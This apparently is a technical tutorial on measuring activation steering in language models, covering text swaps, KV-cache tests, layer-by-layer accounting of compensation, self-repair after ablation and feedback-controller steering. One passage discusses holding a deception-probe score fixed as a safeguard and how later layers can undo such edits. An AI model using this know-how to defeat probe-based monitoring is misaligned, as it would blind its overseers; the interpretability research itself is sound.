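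Medical researchers usually can't observe the mixed cells because, as Pearl notes, they would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. Instead, they usually estimate the missing quantity under assumptions about the population. With a language model, one more run measures S(x0, on) directly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made the same point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought the method to language models.

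Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" only 0.14 times the probability of "she". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then changed the word while holding single neurons or attention heads at their original values, or changed the component while keeping the word the same. The text was the treatment and a part of the model was the mediator, which is the reverse of the text swap. They found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. The effects may not add up in steering, where the push may be large and the two texts may share few words, so researchers have to measure the interaction in each experiment.

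### Reading the score just before the edit

The structure of a transformer provides a second check on the text, and it needs no extra run. Suppose the edit acts on the output of layer L. At the bottom of the model, the activation at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Each layer then computes its output at position i from the activations below it at positions 1 to i. Applying this rule layer by layer gives

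h(L, i) = F(t₁, …, tᵢ)

where h(L, i) is the activation at the hook layer before the edit changes it, the t's are the tokens so far, and F stands for the fixed weights of layers 1 to L. The edit doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects only the layers above L.

The edit can affect the layers below it only by changing which token the model outputs, because that token becomes input at the next step. A shift in the score read just before the edit therefore comes from the text.

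Suppose the score before the edit averages 2.6 over the unedited reply and 3.7 over the steered one. The wording has then raised the score at the hook layer by 1.1, and none of that increase can come from compensation. It needn't equal the content effect of 1.2 measured higher up, because the layers in between also respond to the words.

The argument has a few limits:

- If the experimenter edits several layers, only the reading before the lowest edit is clean. Every higher one already contains the effects of the edits below it.
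- In a looped model such as Ouro-RLTT, an edit made in one pass through the layers reaches the hook layer again in the next. Only the reading in the first pass is safe.
- The weights must stay the same. If someone trains the model with the edit in place, layers 1 to L can change as well.
- Software can round numbers slightly differently when it generates token by token than when it processes a stored text all at once. Comparing two such runs without any edit shows how large these differences are.

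A shift of zero before the edit is weaker evidence than a clear shift, because the steered reply may contain different sentences that happen to score the same on w, or the probe may measure the concept poorly at that layer.

### How much a single word can carry

If the hook layer is the last one, no later layer can carry the edit forward or counteract it. The edit can only change which token comes next, so it can affect later steps only through the tokens.

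In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vector that improves a model's answers to maths problems when added at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. On 1,000 problems, the vector's largest effect on token choice was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "To".

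The team then removed the vector and appended "To" to every prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The remaining quarter must come from the vector's influence on the choice of later tokens, because a last-layer edit leaves no altered activations at earlier tokens for the model to use.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector helped less and didn't align closely with any single token. It mostly made the model more likely to begin with "Step". Adding that word to the prompts also improved accuracy, and when the model always took its most probable token, adding the word improved accuracy more than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector stays active after the opening and so disturbs the steps that follow.

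These vectors came from training on a reward, and the outcome measured was accuracy, so the numbers don't apply to a sadness probe. But the results do show that an experimenter can't dismiss the text route just because x0 and x1 differ by only a word or two at the start. Matched-prefix experiments block that route for the opening by giving both conditions the same opening words.

### Switching the edit off

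After an edit in the middle of the model, both the text and the altered activations can carry the effect forward. In one example from their work on short edits, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a prompt that asked how to make a dangerous drug. The model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether such an effect lasts because of a persistent internal state or because the model keeps reading the words it has already written.

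A test with the model's stored keys and values can separate the effects of wording from those of internal state. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Software stores both in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them at each step. If the edit was on when the model processed a token, that token's stored keys and values above the hook layer still contain the edit's effects after the experimenter switches it off. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers the model only by changing the stored keys and values, once, after the model has read the prompt. Later tokens pick up the change through attention.

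For the cache test, the experimenter lets the model write the first part of a reply with the edit on, then switches the edit off. He feeds in a stored continuation and reads the probe on it twice, once with the original cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same tokens without the edit. For a baseline, he puts the same continuation after the first part of an unedited reply. Suppose the average probe score on the continuation is 3.0 in the baseline, 3.5 with the recomputed cache and 2.9 with the original cache. The earlier words have raised the score by 0.5 (from 3.0 to 3.5), and the stored effects of the edit have lowered it by 0.6 (from 3.5 to 2.9). Comparing only the baseline and the original cache would give a change of −0.1, and the edit would appear to have had almost no lasting effect.

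The continuation has to be the same in all three runs. If the model writes freely after the switch, the texts diverge again and the comparison no longer separates wording from internal state. The two caches for the steered opening should agree, up to rounding, at every layer up to and including the hook layer, because editing that layer's output only affects later layers.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran this comparison on seven open-weight models and measured each model's choice between two options. They computed a direction for valence (how positive or negative an emotional state is) from short passages about states such as relief and dread. In each conversation, the model wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Berg and Kaiser steered the model along the valence direction only during the turns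 about one zone. They then switched the steering off, asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in, and compared the log probabilities of the two names.

In Berg and Kaiser's main example, OLMo-2-32B, the words alone shifted the model's choice. When they recomputed the cache without steering, more positive steering during writing still made the model favour the steered zone. The effect was larger with the original cache. They call the part due to the words the text channel and the additional part the hidden-state channel.

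They also ran the experiment on texts that the model had written without steering. They applied the steering only while the model processed one zone's turns to build the cache, so every condition had identical words. The choice again followed the steering. In one conversation, the log probability of the steered zone exceeded the other's by 3.53 nats with the steered cache and by 1.78 nats with the unsteered one. The model named the same zone both times, so a record of its answers alone would not have shown the change.

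This hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects in OLMo. Berg and Kaiser could even reverse a preference by rebuilding the cache with steering of the opposite sign, although the text still described the steered zone more positively.

They measured the edit's effect on both steered and unsteered texts, so their data also show how much the effect depends on the text (the interaction). When they ran both measurements with the same code, the estimates differed detectably in three models, by 11 to 16% of the effect. The edit therefore had much the same effect on both kinds of text.

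The experiment doesn't show whether later layers compensated for the edit, because it measured choices and not the probe score after the edit. An effect of valence on the final choice shows that later layers didn't erase the edit completely, but they could still have cancelled half of it. The choices were also between meaningless labels, and the relative influence of the words and the stored state may differ in ordinary conversation.

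### Samples, lengths and positions

The dog example uses a single pair of replies for illustration, but one pair is too few to estimate the content effect reliably. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even two unedited replies to the same prompt differ. Suppose the mean scores of such replies have a standard deviation of 1.0. The difference between one x0 and one x1 then has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the content effect of 1.2. With eight replies of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.5 for that prompt, and averaging over prompts reduces it further.

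Starting both runs from the same random seed doesn't solve this, because the replies diverge after the first token that differs. A useful check is to split the unedited replies into two groups and compute the "content effect" between them, which should average about zero over many prompts.

The measurement of compensation is much less noisy because both of its readings use the same words. Berg and Kaiser use this in their fixed-text experiment by subtracting each conversation's unsteered result from its steered one, which removes the influence of the zone names, the order of the turns and the particular passages.

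Reply length can distort the content effect. A sympathetic reply might score high on sadness in its first sentence and low in the practical advice that follows. If the steered model writes the same first sentence and then stops, the mean score rises even though no sentence is sadder. Comparing only the first 60 tokens of every reply removes this problem but ignores the later text, so the experimenter should also report results for the full replies. A plot of the score against token position shows where the difference arises.

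Steering often changes the length of a model's replies. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour alters others. The dominant pattern in these side effects closely followed how much each steering vector changed text length, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. But a simple model in which the side effects pass through length alone explained only 11 to 19% of the variance. The paper interprets the pattern as a real change in how far the model elaborates, rather than a tendency of the automatic judge to give longer texts higher scores. In a text swap, a longer reply can therefore be part of the content change, and trimming every reply to the same length may remove some of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

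Everything around the reply should stay the same too, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the turns. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments with matched texts show why it helps to change one thing at a time. For truthfulness, the text their probe read lacked an instruction from the steering prompt and used a different separator between the parts. Their matched version corrected both differences at once, so, as they point out, they can't tell from it how much each one mattered.

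### Intervals over prompts and claims of no compensation

An experiment with 100 prompts, eight replies to each and 150 tokens per reply yields 120,000 probe readings in each cell. These readings are far from independent, because neighbouring tokens share a sentence and all the replies to one prompt share a topic. If single-token readings have a standard deviation of 2, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.01, which is far too narrow.

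The experimenter should instead average over each prompt's replies to get one value each for compensation, content effect and interaction, and treat the prompts as the sample. If compensation averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8 across the 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 1.34 to 1.66. A bootstrap also gives an interval, without assuming a bell curve. The experimenter draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. Prompts that are variants of one template should be drawn as a group.

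A confidence interval that includes zero is not enough to show that there is no compensation. Suppose someone tests 20 prompts and finds average compensation of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.0, so the result is consistent with no compensation but also with compensation of 1.0, which is a quarter of the push.

In an equivalence test, the default assumption is instead that compensation is large enough to matter. Before looking at the data, the experimenter decides what size would be too small to matter, say anything under 0.4 units in either direction, which is a tenth of the push. He then tests whether the true average is above −0.4 and whether it is below +0.4, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. For the 20 prompts, that interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9, so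 the test fails. If 200 prompts with the same spread gave an average of 0.1, the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.3, and he could conclude that any average compensation was smaller than a tenth of the push.

The same rule applies to a claim that the content hasn't changed, but meeting a given limit takes more replies because the content effect is noisier.

### Text that the unedited model would not write

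S(x1, off) is measured while the unsteered model processes a reply that it would rarely have written. If x1 is odd, some of the 1.2 may be the model's reaction to the oddness, and a probe trained on ordinary stories may give unreliable scores on such text. If the steering is very strong, x1 may be close to nonsense, and the content effect then has no useful interpretation.

Berg and Kaiser guarded against this when choosing steering strengths. They accepted a strength only if at least 75% of the passages written under it passed simple checks for very short replies, repetition and a narrow vocabulary. They also processed the steered passages again with steering off, projected the activations onto the valence direction, and looked for a statistically clear shift in the intended direction. This shift is the content effect of the four-cell design, measured for a different concept. If a model's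 passages stayed coherent but never showed the shift, they used the strongest setting that kept the passages coherent.

To measure how unusual x1 is for the unedited model, the experimenter can compute each reply's average log probability per token with the edit off. If x0 averages −1.1 and x1 averages −1.3, the swap is fairly mild. If x1 averages −4, the unedited model assigns low probability to much of the text.

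Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use the probabilities of stored replies to measure an edit's effect. To find attention heads that control whether a model writes verse, they give it a request for prose but patch in one head's activations from a request for verse. They then measure how much the patch raises the probability of a stored verse reply relative to a stored prose reply. In the dog example, the same calculation would show how strongly the edit favours x1 over x0, without the noise of generating new text.

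To find out how much of the content effect comes from the text being improbable, the experimenter can steer the model in random directions orthogonal to w, keep the replies that are about as improbable as x1, and run the model on them with the edit off. If these replies also raise the sadness score by about 1.2, the content effect has little to do with sadness.

The opposite mismatch affects S(x0, on), where the edited model processes a reply it might not have chosen. Some of the 1.5 units of compensation could therefore be a response to words that don't fit the edited state. Measuring compensation on x1, whose words do fit that state, removes the mismatch. In the dog example, compensation on x1 is 1.3 units, so most of it remains.

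## Measuring compensation layer by layer on a fixed text

In the dog example, the fixed-text run put compensation at 1.5 units on the reply that the model wrote without the edit. That figure is a total for all the layers between the edit and the reading. To find out which parts of the model produced it, the experimenter repeats the two passes over the same tokens, edit off and edit on, and saves the output of every MLP and attention head in between. (The attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and gather different information from earlier tokens.)

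### Adding up what the components write

Call the hook layer L and the later layer M. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the activation at M is the activation at L plus the outputs c of all the components in between:

h(M) = h(L) + Σ c

On a fixed text, the layers up to L compute the same h(L) in both passes, and the edit then adds αw to it. Subtracting the unedited pass from the edited one gives

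Δh(M) = αw + Σ Δc

where Δ stands for "edited minus unedited". Projecting both sides onto w, which has length one, gives the accounting identity:

change in score at M = α + Σ w·Δc

The left side is the fixed-text effect, α is the direct shift, and the sum is the compensation. The identity holds exactly for every token because layers add their outputs to the stream. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, the code has left out a component or saved an output in the wrong place. In models that normalise a component's output before adding it to the stream, for example, the experimenter has to save the normalised version.

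Suppose only three components between the two layers write along the sadness direction. The score at the hook layer averaged 2.6 before the edit, so the full account for the original reply might look like this:

| | Edit off | Edit on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the hook layer, after any edit | 2.6 | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| Attention head in layer 21 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| MLP in layer 22 | −0.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
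| MLP in layer 23 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Score at the later layer | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The MLP in layer 22 supplies most of the 1.5 units. It lowers the sadness score without the edit and raises it with the edit. The MLP in layer 23 adds slightly to the fall.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, do the same subtraction with a different readout. A model's last step gives each possible next token a score, called its logit, by projecting the final activation onto a direction for that token. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token. Self-repair is the change in that logit when the component is removed, minus the change in the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

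### Fading and opposition

The next step is to plot the change in score at every layer above the hook layer. If the edit doesn't change any component's output along w, the line stays flat at −4. The edit's effect can still shrink as the stream grows, because attention and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream (the vector divided by its overall size). If the stream doubles in size between two layers, the same −4 is half as large in the upper layer's input.

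A line that climbs from −4 towards zero shows that something wrote along w, but perhaps not because of the sadness signal, since the layers may damp almost any push. To check this, the experimenter pushes by the same amount along several random directions and measures how much of each push remains along its own direction. The earlier random control measured the sadness score instead. Suppose that, at the later layer, an average of 3.6 units of a 4-unit push remain for random directions, but only 2.5 remain for w. General damping then explains about 0.4 of the 1.5 units of compensation, and the other 1.1 are specific to w.

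A small disturbance to a model's activations leaves the activations in later layers almost unchanged. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models tolerate disturbances equally in all directions. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded how far they had to rotate it to move the activation near the end of the model by a set amount. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

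They summarize their results with an exponent, p. When p is 2, a mixture of two directions needs exactly as large a push as either direction alone. For directions computed from mean differences between matched prompts, such as male and female or rich and poor, p averaged 2.42, which means an even mixture needs a push about 6% larger. For random directions, p averaged 2.03. The effect is small, but p also stayed above 2 for mean-difference directions in the five other models they tried.

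In the Gemma-2-9B example that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot, the wealth and gender directions also disturbed the late layers more than random directions did. If the model instead damps sadness more than it damps random directions, as in the dog example, general tolerance is a poor explanation. However, they measured how far the whole activation moved, not how much of a push survived along its own direction, so we can't use their result to predict what will happen with any particular probe.

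They also used a stricter control that suits this experiment, a direction made by averaging the differences between 30 random pairs of real activations. Such a direction has no particular meaning, but unlike a purely random one, it follows the way natural activations vary. For directions made this way, p averaged 2.05.

### Freezing components

The table of component outputs shows where the 1.5 units entered the stream, but not what caused each output to change. The MLP in layer 22 reads a stream that already contains the altered output of the head in layer 21, so it may be responding to the edit, to the head's change, or to both. To separate these effects, the experimenter runs the same text with the edit on and replaces the head's output with the one saved from the unedited pass. Researchers call this path patching because it lets the edit affect the reading along some paths and blocks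 others.

Suppose that with the head frozen, the MLP in layer 22 changes by +0.8 instead of +1.3, and the MLP in layer 23 still changes by −0.1. Compensation falls from 1.5 to 0.7. The head was therefore responsible for 0.8 units, of which it wrote 0.3 itself and contributed 0.5 through its effect on the MLP in layer 22.

Now suppose he freezes the MLP in layer 22 instead, and the MLP in layer 23 changes by +0.2 rather than −0.1. Compensation falls by 1.0, to 0.5. The frozen MLP had been writing 1.3, but the change in layer 23 makes up 0.3 of that. This drop and the earlier one add up to 1.8, more than the total compensation of 1.5. As with the interaction in the text swap, he should report each run separately instead of forcing the parts to add up.

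Freezing every component above the hook layer should leave the change at exactly −4 at every layer, which makes it a useful test of the code.

### When the probe reads normalised activations

Some experimenters train their probes on the normalised stream. The score is then the raw score divided by the size σ of the activation, and the edit can change σ too. With s for the normalised score without the edit, and σ′ for the size with the edit on,

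change in normalised score = (σ/σ′ − 1)·s + (change in raw score)/σ′

A token with a raw score of 8 and σ = 2 has a normalised score of s = 4. A push of −4 would lower the normalised score by 2 if σ stayed at 2. But the push also shortens the activation by removing part of it. If this reduces σ to σ′ = 1.9, the normalised score falls by only 1.89. The difference of about 0.11 looks like compensation, although no component has responded.

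Because σ′ is smaller, the first term of the formula adds 0.21 and the second falls by a further 0.1. The account should list the net effect of this rescaling separately. The experimenter can measure it by freezing all the components and comparing a run where σ can change with one where σ keeps its unedited value. The accounting identity should use raw scores.

### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers first looked for this kind of compensation by disabling parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed statements about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced a whole attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, making 15 such replacements for each case. This method, called resample ablation, removes what the layer contributed on the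 original prompt.

They expected ablating a layer to lower the logit of the most likely token by at least the layer's direct effect on it, since ablation also deprives later layers of their usual input. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The other attention layers hardly changed.

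The change in the MLPs can be explained without a backup system. They had less to cancel, like the component that always writes minus a quarter of the sadness score it reads. The increase in layer 20 looks more like one part replacing another. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether layer 20 supplied only the missing push towards the answer or also the other information that layer 18 would have passed on.

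Rushing and Nanda repeated the experiment with single attention heads instead of whole layers, and with ordinary training text instead of factual statements. In Pythia-1B, an open model, they tested each head on a million tokens. For many heads, including some in late layers, removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, and the pattern held across model sizes and families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it was sometimes far smaller than the loss and sometimes larger, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head. An average compensation of 1.5 could come from the same kind of spread, with 4 units on some tokens and −1 on others, so the experimenter should plot the distribution as well as the mean.

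Part of the repair came from rescaling. Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation (LayerNorm) follows the heads in the last layer. Yet the logits also recovered after ablations in that layer. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. On 91% of these, ablating the head shrank the final activation, so LayerNorm scaled up what remained. They estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

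They traced another part to MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components but erase less after the ablation. A few neurons accounted for most of this change on each prompt, but they differed between prompts. A search for the neurons behind the 1.3 units in layer 22 should therefore look at each prompt separately, since averaging over prompts could make a few strong responses look like many weak ones.

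Both studies removed components and measured the logits. Steering leaves every component in place and moves the activation along the probe direction by an amount the experimenter chooses, possibly further than ordinary text would. The studies' methods carry over to steering, but their numerical results, such as 30%, don't.

### Steering a happiness probe at one layer

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, steered along probe directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it to rate how happy the story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the activation at the end of the sentence. When they added the happiness probe's weights at layer 8 only, the probe readings rose there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings didn't change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together,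 the effect lasted to the output. The stories were fixed, so a change of wording can't explain the difference.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the disappearance to self-repair. They may be right, but their plots show probe readings at different layers, not the components' outputs, and two other explanations are still possible.

They trained a separate probe for each layer. If the layer 12 probe points in a different direction from the layer 8 probe, it will miss much of the push even if no layer has removed any of it. With a cosine of 0.3 between the two probes, a push of 4 at layer 8 produces a direct shift of only 1.2 at layer 12. The experimenter can avoid mistaking this for compensation by reading the same direction w at every layer and computing the direct shift for any other probe.

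Steering eight layers also adds the probe direction eight times. Unless the experimenter divides the strength by eight, the total strength is much larger than when steering one layer, and the effect might last for that reason alone. A fair comparison would steer one layer at the same total strength.

In the same study, steering with mean-difference vectors worked at a single layer, which it shouldn't have if later layers cancelled every kind of push towards happiness. So the problem seems to lie with the probe direction. Either later layers remove a push along it, or they make little use of that direction, as Sadeghi and Becker's steering results would suggest. The accounting identity can separate these cases. If later layers remove the push, their outputs will include large changes in the opposite direction. If they make little use of it, the score along w will stay raised while the ratings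 stay the same.

### Do later layers pull activations back?

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that layers move disturbed activations back into the regions where activations from natural text lie. They call these regions basins, by analogy with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

They compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same averages and the same correlations between coordinates. Natural activations grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. To shorten an activation, a layer's output must point partly against that activation, which rarely happens by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. After several layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly the natural rate, as if the layers had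 moved them into a more natural region.

Finlayson and colleagues also moved gradually from one natural activation to another and measured how much the output of several layers changed at each step. The output changed little near each natural activation, but between the two was a barrier, where small steps changed it a lot.

On this account, steering works when it carries an activation over a barrier. To test this on steering from English to Chinese, they chose a separate strength for each token so that its activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text they hadn't used for tuning, 6.6% of the most likely next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement supports their account, but they describe the work as largely exploratory. They measured lengths and stretching, but not how much of a push remained along its own direction.

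An experimenter can test their account by steering at several strengths. If components cancel a fixed fraction of any push, the surviving part grows in proportion to the push. If there is a basin, small pushes almost disappear, and a push large enough to cross the barrier stays or even grows. For example, if pushes of −2, −4 and −8 leave −1.2, −2.5 and −5.0 at the later layer, the response is close to proportional. If they leave −0.3, −0.8 and −8.5, the largest push has probably crossed a barrier. Averaging over tokens can blur this difference, because different tokens may cross at different strengths.

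### A learned function or a by-product

Researchers disagree about why later layers counteract a push. Training may have given these layers an error-correcting function. Alternatively, the push may produce activations that never occur naturally, and the counteraction may be a side effect of how the layers' weights process them.

The best evidence for a learned function comes from unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output pointed partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine below −0.1 is extremely unlikely. OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, showed no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training. The opposition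 between layers had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's contribution up and down, and the next layer's opposition to it rose and fell nearly linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, as in self-repair. They note that such extreme changes create states that don't occur in normal use, and that this effect may come from a different mechanism.

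The opposition occurred along some directions but not others. They analysed how a layer responds to small changes in its input, and expressed its response along each direction as a number λ. At −1 the layer cancels the change, at 0 it leaves it alone, and at 0.5 it adds half as much again. Where one layer corrected another, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the directions in which the corrected layer had written most.

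An experimenter can measure λ for the probe direction by making a tiny push before a layer and dividing the change in that layer's output along w by the size of the push. If five layers in a row each have λ = −0.1, and changes in other directions don't feed back into w, a push of −4 should shrink to −4 × 0.9⁵, or about −2.4. Comparing this prediction with the shift measured after the full push shows whether the response stays proportional at larger strengths.

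Compensation doesn't mean that models have learned to resist steering. The Chinchilla model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Its training therefore never involved missing components, yet it compensated when McGrath and colleagues removed one. LayerNorm's rescaling isn't a specific response to the push either, since it follows from dividing by a smaller number.

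More than one mechanism also seems to be involved. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in GPT-2, among other models, but Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between its neighbouring layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list other possible explanations for their results, including general robustness unrelated to error correction, and a mechanism that maps unusual activations back towards natural ones whatever the direction.

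The explanation that fits most of this evidence is that training produces layers which routinely cancel parts of what earlier layers write, and that these layers treat a push as they would any other signal. Two tests on the fixed text could support or undermine it for a particular probe:

- **Ordinary tokens.** In unedited text, the experimenter can check whether the MLP in layer 22 writes less sadness when the incoming score is higher. If its output along w falls by 0.3 for each extra unit, a push of −4 should raise it by 1.2, close to the observed 1.3. The words on high-scoring tokens also differ from those on low-scoring ones, so a match would be suggestive but not conclusive.
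- **Natural scores.** He can set each token's score to one that occurs on similar tokens in neutral replies. If the later layers counteract these edits as strongly, in proportion, as a larger push, unnatural scores can't be the main cause. If compensation appears only with pushes well outside the natural range, the by-product explanation becomes much more likely.

### Edits at every layer

The obvious response to a signal that keeps coming back is to edit more layers. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, steer at every layer and cite the Hydra effect as their reason. This may be sensible for a safeguard, but in an experiment, an edit that holds the score at a target hides compensation from the probe.

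Suppose an experimenter wants to keep the sadness score 4 units below its unedited value at every layer from layer 20 onward. Because the text is fixed, he can calculate the target for each layer from the unedited scores. He applies −4 at layer 20. Layer 21 brings back 0.5, so he applies another −0.5. Layers 22 and 23 bring back 1.1 and 0.4, and he removes those as well. The probe then shows a change of −4 at each of these layers, as if no component had responded. But he has applied a total of −6.0, and the extra 2.0 units are the compensation he removed.

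With edits at several layers, the accounting identity becomes

change in score at M = Σ edits along w + Σ w·Δc

which here is −6.0 + 2.0 = −4.0. The experimenter should record each correction for each layer and token, with its sign. The 2.0 units needn't equal the 1.5 from the single edit, because each layer now faces the full push of −4 instead of one that earlier layers have already weakened.

Gurgurov and colleagues plot how strongly their method steers at each layer and token, which is the right kind of record. But a small trained network sets these strengths to make the desired text more likely, so the plot doesn't measure how much of the signal returned after steering.

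Control engineers have a standard account of why repeated corrections can still leave an error. A heater whose power is proportional to the gap between the target and the actual temperature never quite reaches the target in a cold room, because at the target it would switch off. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common steering methods work in the same way, with layers in place of time. In a simplified version with a single number for the gap e,

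e at the next layer = a·e − a·u + d

where u is the push, a is the share of a change that survives one layer, and d is a disturbance that stands for everything else that moves the gap. If the push is proportional to the gap, u = K·e, the gap settles at

e = d / (1 − a(1 − K))

With a = 0.9 and d = 0.55, a strength of K = 0.5 leaves a gap of 1.0, and K = 0.8 leaves 0.67. No value of K brings the gap to zero, and a very large K makes it alternate between positive and negative from layer to layer.

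Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a second push proportional to the sum of all the gaps so far. This push keeps growing until the gap has closed. In the example, it settles at d/a = 0.61, the push needed at each layer to cancel the disturbance. The recorded push therefore measures the disturbance even though the gap is now zero. Because the accumulated push tends to overshoot, they add a third term that depends on how fast the gap is changing.

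In the proof, the second term cancels only the part of the disturbance that a push can reach through the layers, and only if the whole system is stable. A real model may also have too few layers for the gap to settle.

Plots for an untrained 150-layer model and for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show that proportional steering left a steady gap and that the second term removed most of it. Because an untrained model can also show such a gap, an error that remains under repeated steering is not evidence that the model has learned to oppose the edit.

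On Llama3-8B, the full method reduced toxic outputs to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the best earlier method tested, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures measure the generated text, so they can't show whether the method worked by cancelling compensation.

The same record could help an operator who holds a deception score at a fixed value as a safeguard. If the correction grows during a conversation, the operator could infer that the signal is returning before each edit. On text the model writes freely, however, either the later layers or the new words could be the cause.

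## Checking whether the generated content changed

In the dog example, the wording of the steered reply added 1.2 units to the sadness score, but the probe may have responded to the reply's vocabulary, length or formality rather than to a sadder message.

### What else a probe can respond to

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered two models towards the past, present or future tense. They then turned the steering off and ran their tense probes on each output. When the models were free to write any sentence, 94 to 96% of the outputs had the intended tense and were not broken.

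Many of the steered sentences had a different topic from the unsteered ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about a sunset over the ocean without steering, and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. The main measures didn't detect this change, so the team used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 when the model wrote freely, 0.69 when it had to repeat a given sentence and 0.77 when it had to change the sentence's tense.

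A more specific problem is that emotion probes may detect emotion words rather than emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises this objection to studies that claim to have found emotion circuits but used texts with explicit emotion words. An experimenter can test for this with texts in which the wording and the meaning disagree. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a similar test on probes that identify which capabilities a request requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' joint accuracy was 94% on ordinary requests and 60% on 220 requests with misleading wording, while a classifier that only counts words fell from 83% to 39%. The probes had therefore learned something beyond word counts, but misleading wording still caused many errors.

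Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts in which a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol, and varied only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the reading on their "afraid" vector rose and that on "calm" fell. For a sadness probe, the experimenter could compare a flatly worded note saying the vet couldn't save the dog with a cheerful review of a film about a funeral.

### Independent measures of content

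| Measure | Example for the dog replies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human or model judge | Which of these two replies is more mournful? | The judge may favour longer replies or react to single words |
| Text-only classifier | An emotion classifier scores each reply | Negation, irony and anything unlike its training texts |
| Count of defined events | Does the reply offer comfort, mention the death or suggest a new pet? | Everything outside the definitions |
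| Task outcome | Does the model recommend a grief group or a puppy? | How the model arrived at the recommendation |

A judge should see the replies in random order and shouldn't know which of them the model wrote with steering. It also helps to ask separate questions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, have a model judge score each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the target concept, whether it addresses the user's request and whether it is fluent. They also combine the three in a harmonic mean:

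overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, whichever question received the 1, so the overall score can't show whether steering damaged the language or changed the subject. Across 23 methods, stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. The experimenter therefore has to record all three scores at every strength.

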